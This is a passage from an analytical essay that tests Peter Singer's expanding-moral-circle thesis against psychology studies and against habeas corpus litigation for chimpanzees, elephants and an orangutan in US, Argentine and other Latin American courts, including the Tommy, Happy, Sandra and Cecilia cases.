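Singer's account predicts that reasoning makes it harder for people to favour their own kind, but it describes groups that argue over generations rather than individuals growing up. It can therefore be consistent with the studies of children, in which adults favour humans more than six-year-olds do despite reasoning better. Adults who have learned to eat pigs may also have more to rationalise than children do. The findings do undermine the simpler idea that everyone starts with a narrow moral circle and widens it by reasoning. According to research that Caviola and his co-authors summarise, five-year-olds put more animals at the centre of their moral circle than ten-year-olds do.

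*Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018), a later review, reports that people with wider moral circles tend to show more empathy, take other people's perspectives more readily and rely more on principles of harm and fairness. These are mostly measures of feelings and values rather than skill in argument. The review also describes how easily circles shrink. People include fewer animals when they are about to eat meat, and are more likely to deny an animal moral standing when they want its habitat. Both findings support the view that concern gives way when it becomes inconvenient.

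Sympathy may not improve moral attitudes more than detachment does. *Perspective taking and nonhuman groups* reports two experiments, one on animals and one on artificial entities, in which participants imagined the other's perspective, tried to stay objective or received neutral instructions. Taking the other's perspective increased empathy, which was associated with more favourable moral attitudes, but it had no overall effect on attitudes. When the researchers controlled for empathy and a sense of closeness, staying objective had a positive effect, the reverse of what studies of human groups usually find. This gives Singer some support, but following an instruction to be objective for a few minutes is very different from having to defend one's treatment of apes to someone who disagrees.

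## Whether judges grant rights once the science is undisputed: the American cases

Judges usually have to publish reasons for their decisions, and the losing side can challenge those reasons in a higher court. This resembles the process that Singer thinks widens the moral circle. The Nonhuman Rights Project has asked judges in seven American states to let an ape or an elephant use habeas corpus. Hardly anyone has disputed its experts' account of the animals' abilities, but no judge has freed any of them.

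### Chimpanzees in New York

The first clients were Tommy, who lived in a cage on the trailer lot, and Kiko, who lived in one inside a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Eugene Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, recounts their cases in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). The lawyers argued that it was unlawful to hold the chimpanzees at all. They did not accuse either owner of breaking cruelty laws, and said they were not asking for better conditions, so a judge could not settle the matter by ordering a bigger cage. The cases therefore depended on whether a chimpanzee could be a "person", and the trial judges said no.

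Tommy lost his appeal on 4 December 2014. Five judges in Albany ruled unanimously that chimpanzees cannot have a right to liberty because they cannot bear legal duties, and told the campaigners that they could ask the legislature for more protection. The judges relied partly on a law dictionary that misquoted the scholar John Salmond. In the dictionary's version, he defined a person as a being capable of "rights and duties", but he had written "rights or duties". The Nonhuman Rights Project later traced the mistake and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct it, but by then a court had relied on the ruling to decide another case.

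Kiko lost on 2 January 2015 for a different reason. The appeal judges in Rochester, also unanimous, held that habeas corpus exists to release prisoners, not to change where they live, and Kiko's lawyers wanted to move him to a sanctuary. This applied even if he was a person, a question the judges did not decide. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear either case.

The chimpanzees Hercules and Leo came closest to winning. They lived in a basement laboratory at Stony Brook University, where researchers studied how chimpanzees move. In April 2015 Justice Barbara Jaffe, a trial judge in Manhattan, ordered the university to come to court and justify holding them. Jake Davis, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, writes in *The Importance of Dissent* (2026) that she was the first judge to let an opposing side contest the group's arguments. The state's lawyers defended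 the university at a hearing in May. In July Jaffe ruled against the chimpanzees because she was bound by the decision in Tommy's appeal, issued less than eight months earlier. She called efforts to win rights for chimpanzees understandable and said they might succeed some day.

The Nonhuman Rights Project then filed again for Tommy and Kiko, with more evidence. On 8 June 2017 a third appeals court, in Manhattan, unanimously rejected the petitions. The judges saw no good reason for a second set. They also repeated the earlier points that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties and that a transfer is not a release, and said that animal rights were a question for the legislature.

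On 8 May 2018 the Court of Appeals again declined to hear the case. Fahey voted with his colleagues but wrote a separate opinion admitting that he had struggled with whether the court was right to turn the chimpanzees away in 2015. In a passage Davis quotes, he said that denying a chimpanzee any right to liberty treats it "as a mere resource for human use". He called the question "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy" that courts would eventually have to face.

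Tommy had already left New York when its judges considered his case in 2017 and 2018. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *The DeYoung Prisoners*, public records show that he went to the DeYoung Family Zoo in Michigan in 2015.

### Happy and the other elephants

Most of the later cases were about elephants. In 2019 a Connecticut appeals court rejected a petition for three elephants that belonged to a travelling zoo. In a passage that Ackerman quotes, the judges found no sign that habeas corpus was ever meant for animals, "irrespective of the animal's purported autonomous characteristics". They thought the science made no difference, so they did not need to doubt it. A petition for three elephants at a zoo in Fresno, California, also failed.

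The case of Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo, got further. In 2005 she had repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror. The Court of Appeals agreed to hear her case, the first time any state's highest court had agreed to hear a habeas corpus case brought on behalf of an animal. It ruled against her by five votes to two on 14 June 2022.

The zoo had taken part in this case. Its staff disputed what outside experts could know about Happy herself, and whether a move would be good for her, more than they disputed what elephants in general can do. The majority accepted that elephants have impressive abilities, but held that these did not entitle Happy to the writ, because animals cannot bear duties. They warned that a ruling for Happy would unsettle pet ownership and the use of service animals, and thought any such change should come from the legislature.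 They also noted that her lawyers wanted to move her to another place of confinement.

Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera each wrote a long dissent. Wilson traced the history of habeas corpus to show that judges had used it for people the law then barely protected, including enslaved people and abused wives and children. He thought the majority should have asked whether Happy's confinement was just, instead of whether she fitted a definition of "person". Rivera focused more on Happy's own life and argued that keeping an autonomous animal on display was inherently unjust.

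Fahey had voted to hear the case but reached the mandatory retirement age of 70 before the argument. If he had stayed and sided with Happy, she would still have lost, by four votes to three.

On 21 January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado Springs. The state's habeas statute protects a "person", and the justices held that an elephant is not one. They said their regard for elephants had no bearing on the question.

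New York's highest court heard the case of Happy, an elephant, after declining two rounds of appeals for chimpanzees, and the only judges who would have let any animal use the writ were voting on Happy's case. If judges favoured animals for resembling humans, chimpanzees should have done better than elephants. Happy's lawyers may have benefited from the earlier cases, though, since Fahey's opinion on Tommy, a chimpanzee, came four years before the ruling. Elephants are also famous for their intelligence, so this record is stronger evidence against a preference for close relatives than against a preference for humanlike minds.

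### Seven chimpanzees in Michigan

On 7 December 2023 the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a 109-page complaint in Menominee County, Michigan, on behalf of the seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung zoo. Judge Mary Barglind rejected it on 12 December without requiring the zoo to respond, in an order that the Nonhuman Rights Project describes as one sentence long. The law firm Duane Morris discusses the case in *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case*.

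There was strong evidence about chimpanzees in general but little about these seven. The zoo said in May 2023 that it had closed its primate area to visitors because of COVID-19. That August, Davis watched from the parking lot. The Nonhuman Rights Project reports that he saw one chimpanzee rock back and forth for more than a minute and another violently shake a chain-link fence. A hearing could have established how the animals lived and whether they were suffering. Campaigners are right to call their evidence about the species undisputed, but nobody has tested their claims about these seven in court.

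Three Court of Appeals judges heard the group's lawyers on 14 October 2025 and ruled against them three days later. Ackerman, writing for a unanimous court, cited two Michigan Supreme Court decisions to show that the state had kept the old rule that captive animals are property. One, from 1888, recognised a right to take wild animals for food, and the other, from 1893, held that dogs are their owners' property. A lower court could not overrule these decisions or create an exception to them, so the complaint failed without the zoo having to respond.

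Ackerman added that he would not have changed the rule even if he could. He objected that an exception for intelligent animals has "no natural stopping point." He was rejecting any use of intelligence as the test, so better evidence of the chimpanzees' intelligence would not have helped them.

The group asked the state's Supreme Court to take the case. This time the zoo took part and asked the justices to refuse, according to Michigan Public's *UP zoo says MI Supreme Court should say no to human rights* (2026). On 17 July 2026 the justices declined the case, saying in one sentence that they were "not persuaded that the questions presented should be reviewed". Their order left Ackerman's opinion in force as an authority on Michigan law, though they did not rule on whether chimpanzees are persons.

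Welch, the only one of the seven justices to dissent, concluded that the court should hear the case, but not that the chimpanzees were persons or should be released. She objected that the decisions of 1888 and 1893 had nothing to do with habeas corpus, and that neither considered whether an owned animal could ever use it. She was right, because a ruling that a dog belongs to its owner settles who can sue over the dog, but not what the owner may do to it. Ackerman's stronger point was that he could find no common-law authority for giving the writ to any animal.

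Welch also rejected Blackstone's account of property as "despotic dominion", which Blackstone drew from the Book of Genesis. Andrew Linzey, Clair Linzey and Amanda Muskat had pointed out to the court that "despotic" does not appear in the first chapter of Genesis, and said that scholars and theologians widely take "dominion" there to mean care. Welch added that the American government had used the same idea of dominion to justify conquering Native American nations.

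The most striking evidence in her opinion is a story about Bruno, a chimpanzee whom researchers had taught some American Sign Language and who later lived in a cage at a biomedical facility. When a visiting scientist, Mark Bodamer, asked his name, Bruno signed "key out" instead. Bodamer signed that he had not understood, and Bruno repeated it. Bodamer replied that he could not let him out, and Bruno walked to the back of the cage. This is one man's recollection, and Bruno may have been asking only for an open door. Even so, his request is some evidence against the claim that nobody can tell what a captive ape wants.

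Welch cited Singer in a sentence about people expanding their circle of moral concern, which shows that Singer's argument can reach a judge, though Singer had also sent the court a brief in the case. The other six justices had the same briefs and refused the case without giving reasons. If argument puts pressure on people by forcing them to defend what they do, a court that can refuse a case in one sentence avoids much of that pressure.

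### The request to think again

On 6 August the Nonhuman Rights Project asked the justices to reconsider. Its *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) points out that Michigan's highest court had rejected Blackstone before, in 1960, when it allowed wives to sue for the loss of a husband's companionship, as husbands already could for a wife's. The court then called the older cases "a monument to blind adherence to worn-out precedent". The example shows that judges can change an old rule when they think society has moved on, but not that they will do so for animals, since married women could already vote and were legal persons by 1960.

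DeYoung Family Zoo replied on 24 August with its *Defendants-Appellees' Response to Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026). Its lawyers argued that release was "entirely illusory" because the chimpanzees were born in captivity and could never survive in the wild. A sanctuary would also confine them, they said, probably in a state such as Florida or Texas whose courts would again treat them as property. They added that the sanctuaries in those states hold federal exhibitor licences, as zoos do.

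They also accused the Nonhuman Rights Project of using the animals to raise money, and compared the case to that of Naruto, a macaque who took photographs of himself with a photographer's camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued on the monkey's behalf, claiming he owned the copyright, then settled with the photographer and tried to withdraw the appeal. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected the claim and criticised PETA for putting its own interests first.

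This is a fair worry, because an ape cannot dismiss a lawyer who pursues the wrong goal. But children cannot choose their guardians either, and courts supervise those guardians rather than refuse to hear children's cases. The zoo's lawyers answered that judges have thousands of years' experience of human interests but very little insight into animals' interests. That would be a reason for caution about any decision made for the chimpanzees, including the decision to keep them at the zoo.

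The lawyers exaggerated when they claimed that every American court to consider the issue had relied on the social contract. The judges in Kiko's first appeal ruled on the ground that transferring him would not amount to releasing him. No decision on the motion appears to have been reported by early December.

### Two elephants in Honolulu

Mari and Vaigai, Asian elephants aged 51 and 41, have lived at the Honolulu Zoo since 1982 and 1992. blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026) reports that a trial court dismissed their habeas petition in 2024. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026, finding that elephants are not "persons" under Hawaii's habeas statute. The Hawaii Supreme Court agreed in June to hear the case.

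In his brief for the elephants Mari and Vaigai, Fahey argued that entitlement to the writ should depend on a being's autonomy, and that the two deserve at least a hearing. He called the evidence of elephants' autonomy "overwhelming" and "unrebutted".

The justices heard the case on 9 November in the theatre of a Honolulu school, in front of about 500 pupils. Angarone reports that Davis asked the justices to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they could go free, so even a victory would not immediately move the elephants. His group complains that the elephants' enclosure covers 1.5 acres, whereas wild elephants could roam about 6,400. Patricia Sendao, a lawyer for the city, called the request "a sweeping pronouncement that fundamentally alters our laws regarding animal welfare". The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

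### Why judges refused

The judges gave six main grounds for refusal, and better evidence about the animals' minds would do little to overcome most of them.

| Ground for refusal | Cases | Could evidence about the animals change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Animals cannot bear legal duties | Tommy (2014), Tommy and Kiko (2017), Happy (2022), Michigan (2025) | Only evidence that they can bear duties |
| Earlier decisions bind the judge, including those that treat animals as property | Hercules and Leo (2015), Michigan (2025) | No, unless a higher court changes the rule |
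| The statute covers only "persons", and the animal is not one | Colorado (2025), Hawaii appeals court (2026) | No |
| The legislature should decide | Tommy (2014), Tommy and Kiko (2017), Happy (2022) | It might persuade legislators |
| A ruling would disrupt society or have no clear limit | Happy (2022), Michigan (2025) | Perhaps, if it showed a clear gap between species |
| Moving to a sanctuary is not release | Kiko (2015), Tommy and Kiko (2017), Happy (2022) | No |

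The science has gone largely undisputed partly because the animals' opponents did not need to dispute it. Most of the judges could accept everything the primatologists said and still refuse to grant rights. If they had refused because they thought chimpanzees were unthinking, Singer would expect the primatologists to change the judges' minds.

Those who hold that rights belong to humans can say that the judges applied the law correctly. That explanation fits the rulings about duties and statutes, but it fits Kiko's first appeal less well, because those judges assumed for the sake of argument that a chimpanzee could be a person.

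If judges refuse rights because granting them would require too much sacrifice, only fear of setting a precedent can explain why they refuse in cases that would require little. The majority in Happy's case stated that fear explicitly, but they also gave other reasons, and the Colorado justices based their refusal on the wording of a statute.

The objection that transfer is not release is a bigger problem for campaigners than they admit. In New York they argued that holding the chimpanzees was wrong whatever the conditions, but a chimpanzee cannot leave a sanctuary either. The best reply is that habeas corpus does not always end in complete freedom, as the cases of children show. But this reply makes conditions important, because a judge has to decide that the sanctuary is better. In Michigan the lawyers did describe the conditions, including a lack of outdoor space all winter, which makes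 the request for a transfer easier to defend.

Leaving the matter to legislatures is reasonable when a ruling could affect farms, laboratories and millions of pets. But judges developed the common-law rules about animals and habeas corpus, and the Nonhuman Rights Project cites Michigan decisions that describe updating the common law as the court's duty.

### Whether dissents come first

The Nonhuman Rights Project has never obtained an order to release an ape or an elephant. Every appeals court to rule on one of its habeas petitions has ruled against the animal. Its main procedural success is Jaffe's 2015 order to the university. Three judges, Wilson, Rivera and Welch, have dissented. Fahey and Jaffe expressed sympathy but ruled against the chimpanzees.

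Davis is hopeful about this record. He compares the law to a wall from which each sympathetic judge removes a brick, and counts Welch's opinion as the fourth from a state's highest court to find merit in the group's arguments. His idea of what a dissent can do comes from a biography of John Marshall Harlan, the only Supreme Court justice to vote against racially segregated railway carriages in 1896. The court did not reject the principle Harlan had opposed until 1954.

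Harlan's dissent is better remembered than the lone dissents that led nowhere because his side eventually won. Unlike apes, the people whose rights Harlan defended could organise, bring their own lawsuits and, in some states, vote.

The votes do not show a steady rise in support either. Two of seven judges sided with Happy in 2022, and none of six sided with the Colorado elephants in 2025. In 2026, the Michigan judges voted only on whether to hear a case, and one of seven, Welch, wanted to. The courts and the legal questions differed, so these figures cannot establish a decline.

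Courts have also relied on earlier losses. The 2014 ruling against Tommy bound Jaffe, who therefore ruled against Hercules and Leo the next year. Ackerman quoted the rulings from New York, Connecticut and Colorado to show that American courts were unanimous. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, Hawaii's appeals court then relied on Ackerman's opinion, and lawyers opposing the release of elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo cited it. Sympathetic judges quote one another as well. Welch, for example, repeated Jaffe's remark that efforts to win rights for chimpanzees were understandable, but judges may ignore a dissent from another state.

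Fahey is the best evidence for the hopeful reading. He sat on the court that declined the chimpanzees' cases in 2015, doubted that decision in 2018, later voted to hear Happy's appeal and is now arguing for the elephants in Hawaii. He gained nothing obvious by changing his mind, and the reasons he gave were about the nature of autonomy and the purpose of the writ. This is how Singer thinks reasoning should affect someone with power over other beings. But the change took years, and by the time Fahey publicly argued for an animal's release, he no longer had a vote on the court.

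A win in Hawaii would end the run of defeats, but it would be weak evidence of a general pattern unless other states followed. The critics are describing what has happened so far, whereas Davis is making a forecast that may come true but has only modest support from the thirteen-year record.

### What became of the chimpanzees

Tommy appears to have died in February 2022. The Nonhuman Rights Project learned of this from government records it received on 30 November 2023. The records described him as "curled up in his sleeping spot" inside a building at the DeYoung zoo. PETA announced in 2016 that it intended to sue the zoo over Tommy and Louie under the Endangered Species Act, but it never filed the case. The New York courts left Kiko with his owners in Niagara Falls.

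Hercules and Leo reached a sanctuary even though Jaffe had ruled against them. They went back to the research centre in Louisiana that owned them, which in 2018 sent them to Project Chimps, a sanctuary in Georgia. The publicity from the lawsuit may have helped, but their owner made the decision.

The seven chimpanzees in Michigan remain at the zoo. Louie arrived there in 2010, when he was six weeks old. Four of the others are adults from a now-closed Missouri breeding business that supplied chimpanzees to the exotic animal trade and the entertainment industry. A fifth, also from Missouri, gave birth at the zoo in August 2017 to a daughter, whom the zoo took away from her. The daughter is the seventh chimpanzee in the case. Her lawyers do not know her name, so they call her Prisoner C in the complaint.

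## Where an ape won in court, and why: Argentina, Brazil and Austria

In November 2016 a judge in Mendoza, in western Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia. Five months later she left her cement cage for a sanctuary in Brazil. No American judge has made such an order, so hers is the best case for studying what makes a court willing to free an ape, although the zoo's owner had agreed to let her go well before the judge ruled. Most other attempts outside the United States failed.

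### Early attempts in Brazil and Austria

In 2005 a group of prosecutors, academics and animal welfare organisations asked a court in Salvador, in north-eastern Brazil, to free Suica, a chimpanzee in the city's zoo. The judge accepted the petition and asked the authorities for their side, although he could have rejected it at once because she was not human. Suica died before he could rule, and he closed the case. El Maule Informa, a Chilean news outlet, still lists her among the South American precedents for animal rights. Her case shows only that a judge thought the question deserved an answer, which is about as far as Barbara Jaffe went for Hercules and Leo in New York.

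In 2011, judges refused to grant habeas corpus to Jimmy, a chimpanzee at a zoo in Niterói, near Rio de Janeiro, on the grounds that it protects only human beings.

Austrian campaigners tried a different approach for a chimpanzee they called Matthias Hiasl Pan. The animal shelter where he lived had money trouble, and his supporters feared that he would end up abroad. In 2007 they asked a district court to appoint a guardian for him, as it might for an adult who cannot manage their own affairs. A guardian could have accepted donations on his behalf and sued in his name. The judge refused because Hiasl was neither mentally impaired nor in immediate danger, which avoided deciding whether he was a person. Appeals in Austria failed, even though the country's civil code already stated that animals are not things. His supporters then applied to the European Court of Human Rights but never won a ruling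 that he was a person.

### Sandra in the headlines and in the rulings

Sandra, an orangutan, came from a German zoo to the Buenos Aires city zoo in the 1990s. In November 2014 the Association of Officials and Lawyers for Animal Rights (AFADA), an Argentine group, asked for habeas corpus on her behalf. Two courts refused, and AFADA appealed to the Federal Chamber of Criminal Cassation, which ruled on 18 December.

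News of a historic victory spread within days. *In landmark ruling, orangutan granted legal 'person' status in Argentina* (Barajas, 2014) relayed local reports that Sandra had won some basic rights and could live in a sanctuary. The ruling, available in English in *Translation of Argentine Court Ruling* (Mountain, 2014), is very short. Two of the three judges wrote in a single sentence that animals are "entitled to rights" and must therefore be recognised as subjects of rights, the term Spanish-speaking lawyers use for legal persons. They cited only two books, both by Eugenio Zaffaroni, a former justice of Argentina's Supreme Court. The third judge agreed only that the case belonged in the city's courts, and all three sent it there.

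Wise (2014), in *Reviewing the Case of Sandra the Orangutan in Argentina*, noticed that none of the quotations in the press came from the decision. As far as he could tell, the judges had neither granted the writ nor ordered anyone to move Sandra.

In March 2015 AFADA and the constitutional lawyer Andrés Gil Domínguez filed a new case as an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. They claimed that the city was violating Sandra's rights to move freely, not to be property and not to suffer physical or psychological harm. The city answered that animals cannot be legal persons. Judge Elena Liberatori ruled for Sandra on 21 October, in *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2015).

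Liberatori relied mainly on Argentina's cruelty law of 1954, which punishes anyone who makes an animal the "victim" of cruel acts. She inferred that the law protects animals themselves and not their owners' property, much as the 23 law professors in the Michigan case did from American statutes. She also cited an article of the civil code that forbids people to abuse their rights, which limits what an owner may do. Her other examples were fourteen sniffer dogs that the customs service had retired with food, housing and health care, and a support dog with set hours and holidays at a Chilean court. These were weaker, because an employer can treat a dog generously without the dog having any claim to that treatment.

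She called Sandra a "non-human person" but warned against concluding that Sandra had human rights. One of the experts, Héctor Ferrari, had told her that putting a dress on a dog is also a form of mistreatment. She recognised Sandra's right to be free from cruelty and to have the best quality of life possible in her circumstances, but not a right to liberty. She ordered three experts to write a binding report on what the city should do, and told the city to provide a suitable habitat and activities that would preserve Sandra's mental abilities.

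Both sides appealed. On 14 June 2016, in *Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales*, three judges (Díaz, Schafrik de Núñez and Juan Lima, 2016) struck out the declaration that Sandra was a subject of law. They noted that scholars disagree about whether animals have rights, but thought they didn't need to settle the question because everyone accepted that she must not suffer cruelty. They also cancelled the binding report because it left the city not knowing what it had to do. They kept the city's duty to give her suitable conditions and specified daily activities, regular health checks and stress measurements.

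The same judges refused to send her to a sanctuary. No expert had recommended it, and two veterinarians had warned of the trauma of the journey and of breaking old bonds. An earlier transfer, to a zoo in Córdoba in 2007, had gone badly, and staff there had separated her from the male who shared her enclosure.

The ruling that made Sandra famous as a legal person stood for less than eight months. Later accounts often omit this. The English summary of the appeal in Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Orangutana Sandra-Sentencia de Cámara* does not mention that the appeal court cancelled the declaration. Martínez and Porcelli (2020), in *La subjetividad jurídica de los animales según la jurisprudencia argentina*, set out to compare every Argentine ruling on the subject up to 2018, but their table omits the appeal.

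The appeal judges still left the city free to transfer Sandra if scientific advice supported it, and Liberatori's court went on supervising. In September 2016 an order in *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2016) let the campaigners visit Sandra so that the court could check whether the city was obeying. Villarino (2021), a member of Liberatori's staff, describes in *Sandra* how the court then tried to define "the greatest possible wellbeing". Two experts recorded how much time Sandra spent eating, resting and using the objects in her enclosure, and concluded that she needed a place where she could do things she could not do at the zoo. They then drew up a questionnaire from international protocols to compare sanctuaries in Brazil, Spain and Florida, and the Center for Great Apes in Florida came out best. Veterinarians examined Sandra under anaesthetic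 and found her fit to travel, and she moved to the center in 2019.

The appeal judges had treated Sandra's welfare as a collective good that any inhabitant of the city could defend in court. So, strictly speaking, she left because of the city's duty rather than a right of her own. But outsiders could enforce that duty, which is much of what campaigners want from a right.

### Cecilia's case from claim to sanctuary

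Cecilia lived at a zoo owned by the province of Mendoza. Her two companions died, Charly in July 2014 and Xuxa in January 2015. The Spanish branch of the Great Ape Project, whose director had visited the zoo and denounced its conditions, asked for an autopsy on Xuxa (Proyecto Gran Simio, 2017). AFADA then petitioned for habeas corpus. It described a small cage with a cement floor and no bedding, where temperatures rose above 40°C in summer and fell below freezing in winter, and asked for Cecilia to be moved to a Great Ape Project-affiliated sanctuary in Sorocaba, near São Paulo.

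The province at first wanted the case dismissed. Its attorney argued that a chimpanzee is a thing under the civil code, that nobody had detained a human being, and that the zoo had existed by law since 1897. In July 2015 the judge, María Alejandra Mauricio, visited the zoo and found Cecilia in the only sunny corner of the cage, beside an empty water dispenser and walls painted with trees.

After a hearing that September, the province offered to send Cecilia to another zoo, Bubalcó, in the south of the country. At a later hearing it agreed with AFADA that Sorocaba was the best option. GAP Project's *Judge of Mendoza, Argentina, decides to send Cecilia to Brazil* (2016) announced the choice on 3 March, eight months before the final ruling. Officials expected the formalities to take three to six months, and Mauricio allowed six months for them.

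Nobody was contesting the move by the time the judge ruled on 3 November in Tercer Juzgado de Garantías' *Presented by A.F.A.D.A about the Chimpanzee “Cecilia”* (2016). She granted habeas corpus, declared Cecilia a "non human legal person" and ordered the transfer to take place before autumn, "as agreed by the parties". The Great Ape Project's announcement, *Historic court ruling in Argentina orders zoo chimpanzee is moved to Sanctuary* (2016), traced the decision to a conciliation hearing.

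Mauricio recognised Cecilia's right "to live in an environment and conditions appropriate for her species", and based it on two arguments. The first came from environmental law. Argentina's constitution protects natural and cultural heritage, and she held that Cecilia's welfare was part of the heritage of the people of Mendoza, so an association could sue to protect it. The second was that great apes are legal persons because they feel, reason and are self-aware. This is hard to reconcile with the first argument, because a community's heritage belongs to it and a person cannot belong to anyone. To support the claim of personhood, Mauricio put a chimpanzee's intellect at the level of a four-year-old's, and pointed out that newborn babies are persons although they cannot exercise their rights.

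Hugo Pometti, a citizen, used the first argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He sued to keep Cecilia in Mendoza to preserve the natural and cultural heritage, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Pometti, Hugo c/ Provincia de Mendoza s/ acción de amparo*. A court decided his case in January 2017, and Cecilia left in April.

Mauricio did not accept everything AFADA said. She refused to call the zoo's original decision to keep chimpanzees illegal, because the authorities had followed the law and standards of their day. She also wrongly described a Universal Declaration of Animal Rights as approved by the United Nations, the same error the judges in Sandra's appeal had made. Animal advocates proclaimed the declaration at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in 1978.

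Press reports again went further than the court. The Independent reported that Mauricio had agreed to pass Cecilia's care to AFADA, but her orders don't include this. It also quoted her on a species' right to live in its natural habitat, but Brazil has no wild chimpanzees, and in her formal order she promised only suitable conditions.

Mauricio gave no figure for the cost of the move. The province had to obtain permits and certificates, get Cecilia to Buenos Aires and then fly her to São Paulo. GAP Project's *Cecília on her way* (2017) reports that the provincial environment secretary travelled with her and had supported her release throughout. Mauricio wrote that the city lacked the financial and administrative means to provide a truly appropriate enclosure. Sending Cecilia away was therefore probably cheaper than keeping her well, though not cheaper than leaving her where she was.

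In August 2017, more than four months after she arrived at the sanctuary, she was still alone in her enclosure and being treated for depression, while a male named Marcelino called to her from nearby (Sulleiro, 2017, *Love beckons for recovering chimp in Brazil refuge*).

### Testing the explanations

Argentine law gave campaigners two advantages. Since 1994 the constitution has let associations sue over collective interests such as the environment, so a court could hear a case about an animal's welfare even if no human had suffered. Argentine judges also need not follow earlier rulings, as Martínez and Porcelli explain, whereas Jaffe had to apply a decision against Tommy. These rules don't guarantee a victory. Two Argentine courts rejected Sandra's case in 2014, and judges in Brazil and Austria, whose legal systems are also based on codes, rejected Jimmy's and Hiasl's.

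The choice of judge seems to have mattered more. Carman, an anthropologist, and Berros, a legal scholar, interviewed Liberatori and Mauricio for *El diseño de un dispositivo de inclusión en torno a los grandes simios* (2024), and report that both consider themselves animal advocates. Liberatori told them she had wanted to be a lawyer since she was 14 so that she could defend animals' rights. She said she felt more like Sandra's mother than her judge. She gives money to the Florida sanctuary, which in 2021 issued a certificate naming her Sandra's adoptive parent.

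This weakens the cases as evidence for Singer's theory. He expects argument to change the minds of people who begin with a narrower view, whereas Liberatori had held her wider view since childhood. Eugene Fahey, who came to doubt his own court's decision, is a better example. But Liberatori's sympathies do not explain the whole outcome. Three appeal judges with no attachment to Sandra overruled Liberatori on personhood and still required the city to look after Sandra properly.

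The province's willingness to give up its animals best explains why Cecilia's case ended so smoothly. By the time she left, it had turned its zoo into an "ecopark", and it went on giving up animals afterward. Mauricio had only asked the legislature to help the zoo's elephants, without declaring them persons. Yet El Cuco Digital's *Pocha y Guillermina viajarán desde Mendoza a Brasil en mayo* (2022) reports that the provincial government was arranging to send two of them, a mother and daughter, to a Brazilian sanctuary. Notife's *Tras años de espera, la elefanta Kenya será trasladada a un santuario* describes similar plans for a third, after more than seven years of preparation. The province might well have given up Cecilia eventually, even without a ruling that she was a person.

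But the province resisted at first. It asked Mauricio to dismiss the case, then proposed another zoo, and agreed to the sanctuary only after her inspection, two hearings and several expert reports. It was also under pressure from abroad over Arturo, a polar bear at the same zoo whom newspapers called the saddest in the world. The lawsuit probably helped create the agreement that made the final ruling easy. The city of Buenos Aires became willing even later, after fighting Sandra's lawyers through the appeal.

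The outcome fits the cost view's prediction that courts will grant binding rights only where a ruling moves a single animal and harms no industry. Neither Mendoza nor Buenos Aires lost a business or a research programme. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because moving Jimmy or the American chimpanzees would not have harmed an industry either, and their cases failed. Sympathetic judges and open rules about who may sue seem to make a difference, but only when a ruling has such limited effects. Two successes are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

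### Whether other courts followed

The first Argentine court ruling to build on Sandra's case concerned dogs. In November 2015, before the appeal judges struck out Liberatori's declaration, a Buenos Aires appeals court let an animal welfare group keep 68 dogs that the authorities had found starving and sick in a woman's home. Martínez and Porcelli report that the judges called animals "living beings capable of having rights" and cited Sandra's case. Paola Cavalieri had hoped for this kind of spread beyond apes. But the cruelty law might have protected the dogs without any mention of rights.

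The precedent did little for other apes. AFADA asked for the release of Martín, Sasha and Kangoo, three chimpanzees at the zoo where Sandra was still living, and again proposed sending them to Sorocaba. In December 2018 the city's highest court refused. Two judges in the majority endorsed the lower court's decision. Citing the 2014 ruling on Sandra, the lower court had accepted that animals are subjects of rights, but it held that they do not have the same rights as humans and cannot use habeas corpus. It had also complained that AFADA had not proved poor living conditions. A third judge wrote that the civil code treats animals as movable property. The dissenting judge, Alicia Ruiz, objected that nobody had explained why a subject of rights should be unable to use the writ. She had identified the weakness in the Argentine rulings, which is that a court can call an ape a subject of rights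 without ordering it to be moved.

In Colombia a lawyer cited Cecilia's case when he petitioned for Chucho, a spectacled bear whom the authorities had moved to the Barranquilla zoo. He wanted Chucho transferred to a nature reserve. A lower court refused, but in 2017 a Supreme Court judge granted habeas corpus. Unlike Cecilia's keepers, the foundation that runs the zoo contested the case to the end. It challenged the order as a breach of due process and won before other judges of the same court. Colombia's Constitutional Court also sided with the zoo in Corte Constitucional (2020), holding that habeas corpus protects human liberty.

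In January 2022, Ecuador's Constitutional Court went further than any Argentine court had. Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived in a woman's home for 18 years when officials seized her and put her in a zoo, where she died within weeks, before the court ruled. The woman had sought habeas corpus to get her back. The judges recognised that wild animals in general have rights. They also found that the woman had violated Estrellita's rights by keeping her as a pet, and that the officials had violated them by moving her without considering her needs. Unlike Mauricio's ruling, this one binds lower courts.

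Fundación Justicia Interespecie has since filed Chile's first habeas corpus petition for an animal, on behalf of Sandai, an orangutan at the Buin Zoo near Santiago. The group told the court that a sanctuary had agreed to take him. El Maule Informa reports that 21 animal rights experts from around the world support the petition. No court appears to have ordered Sandai's transfer, and no ruling since 2024 appears to have freed another ape.

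## What parliaments and voters have granted apes

American judges repeatedly told campaigners to take their case to legislators, which campaigners had been doing since the 1990s. Legislators have given apes more than most judges have, but nearly all the laws they have passed protect apes rather than grant them rights. Politicians who endorsed rights for apes mostly did so in non-binding motions.

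### New Zealand and the European Union

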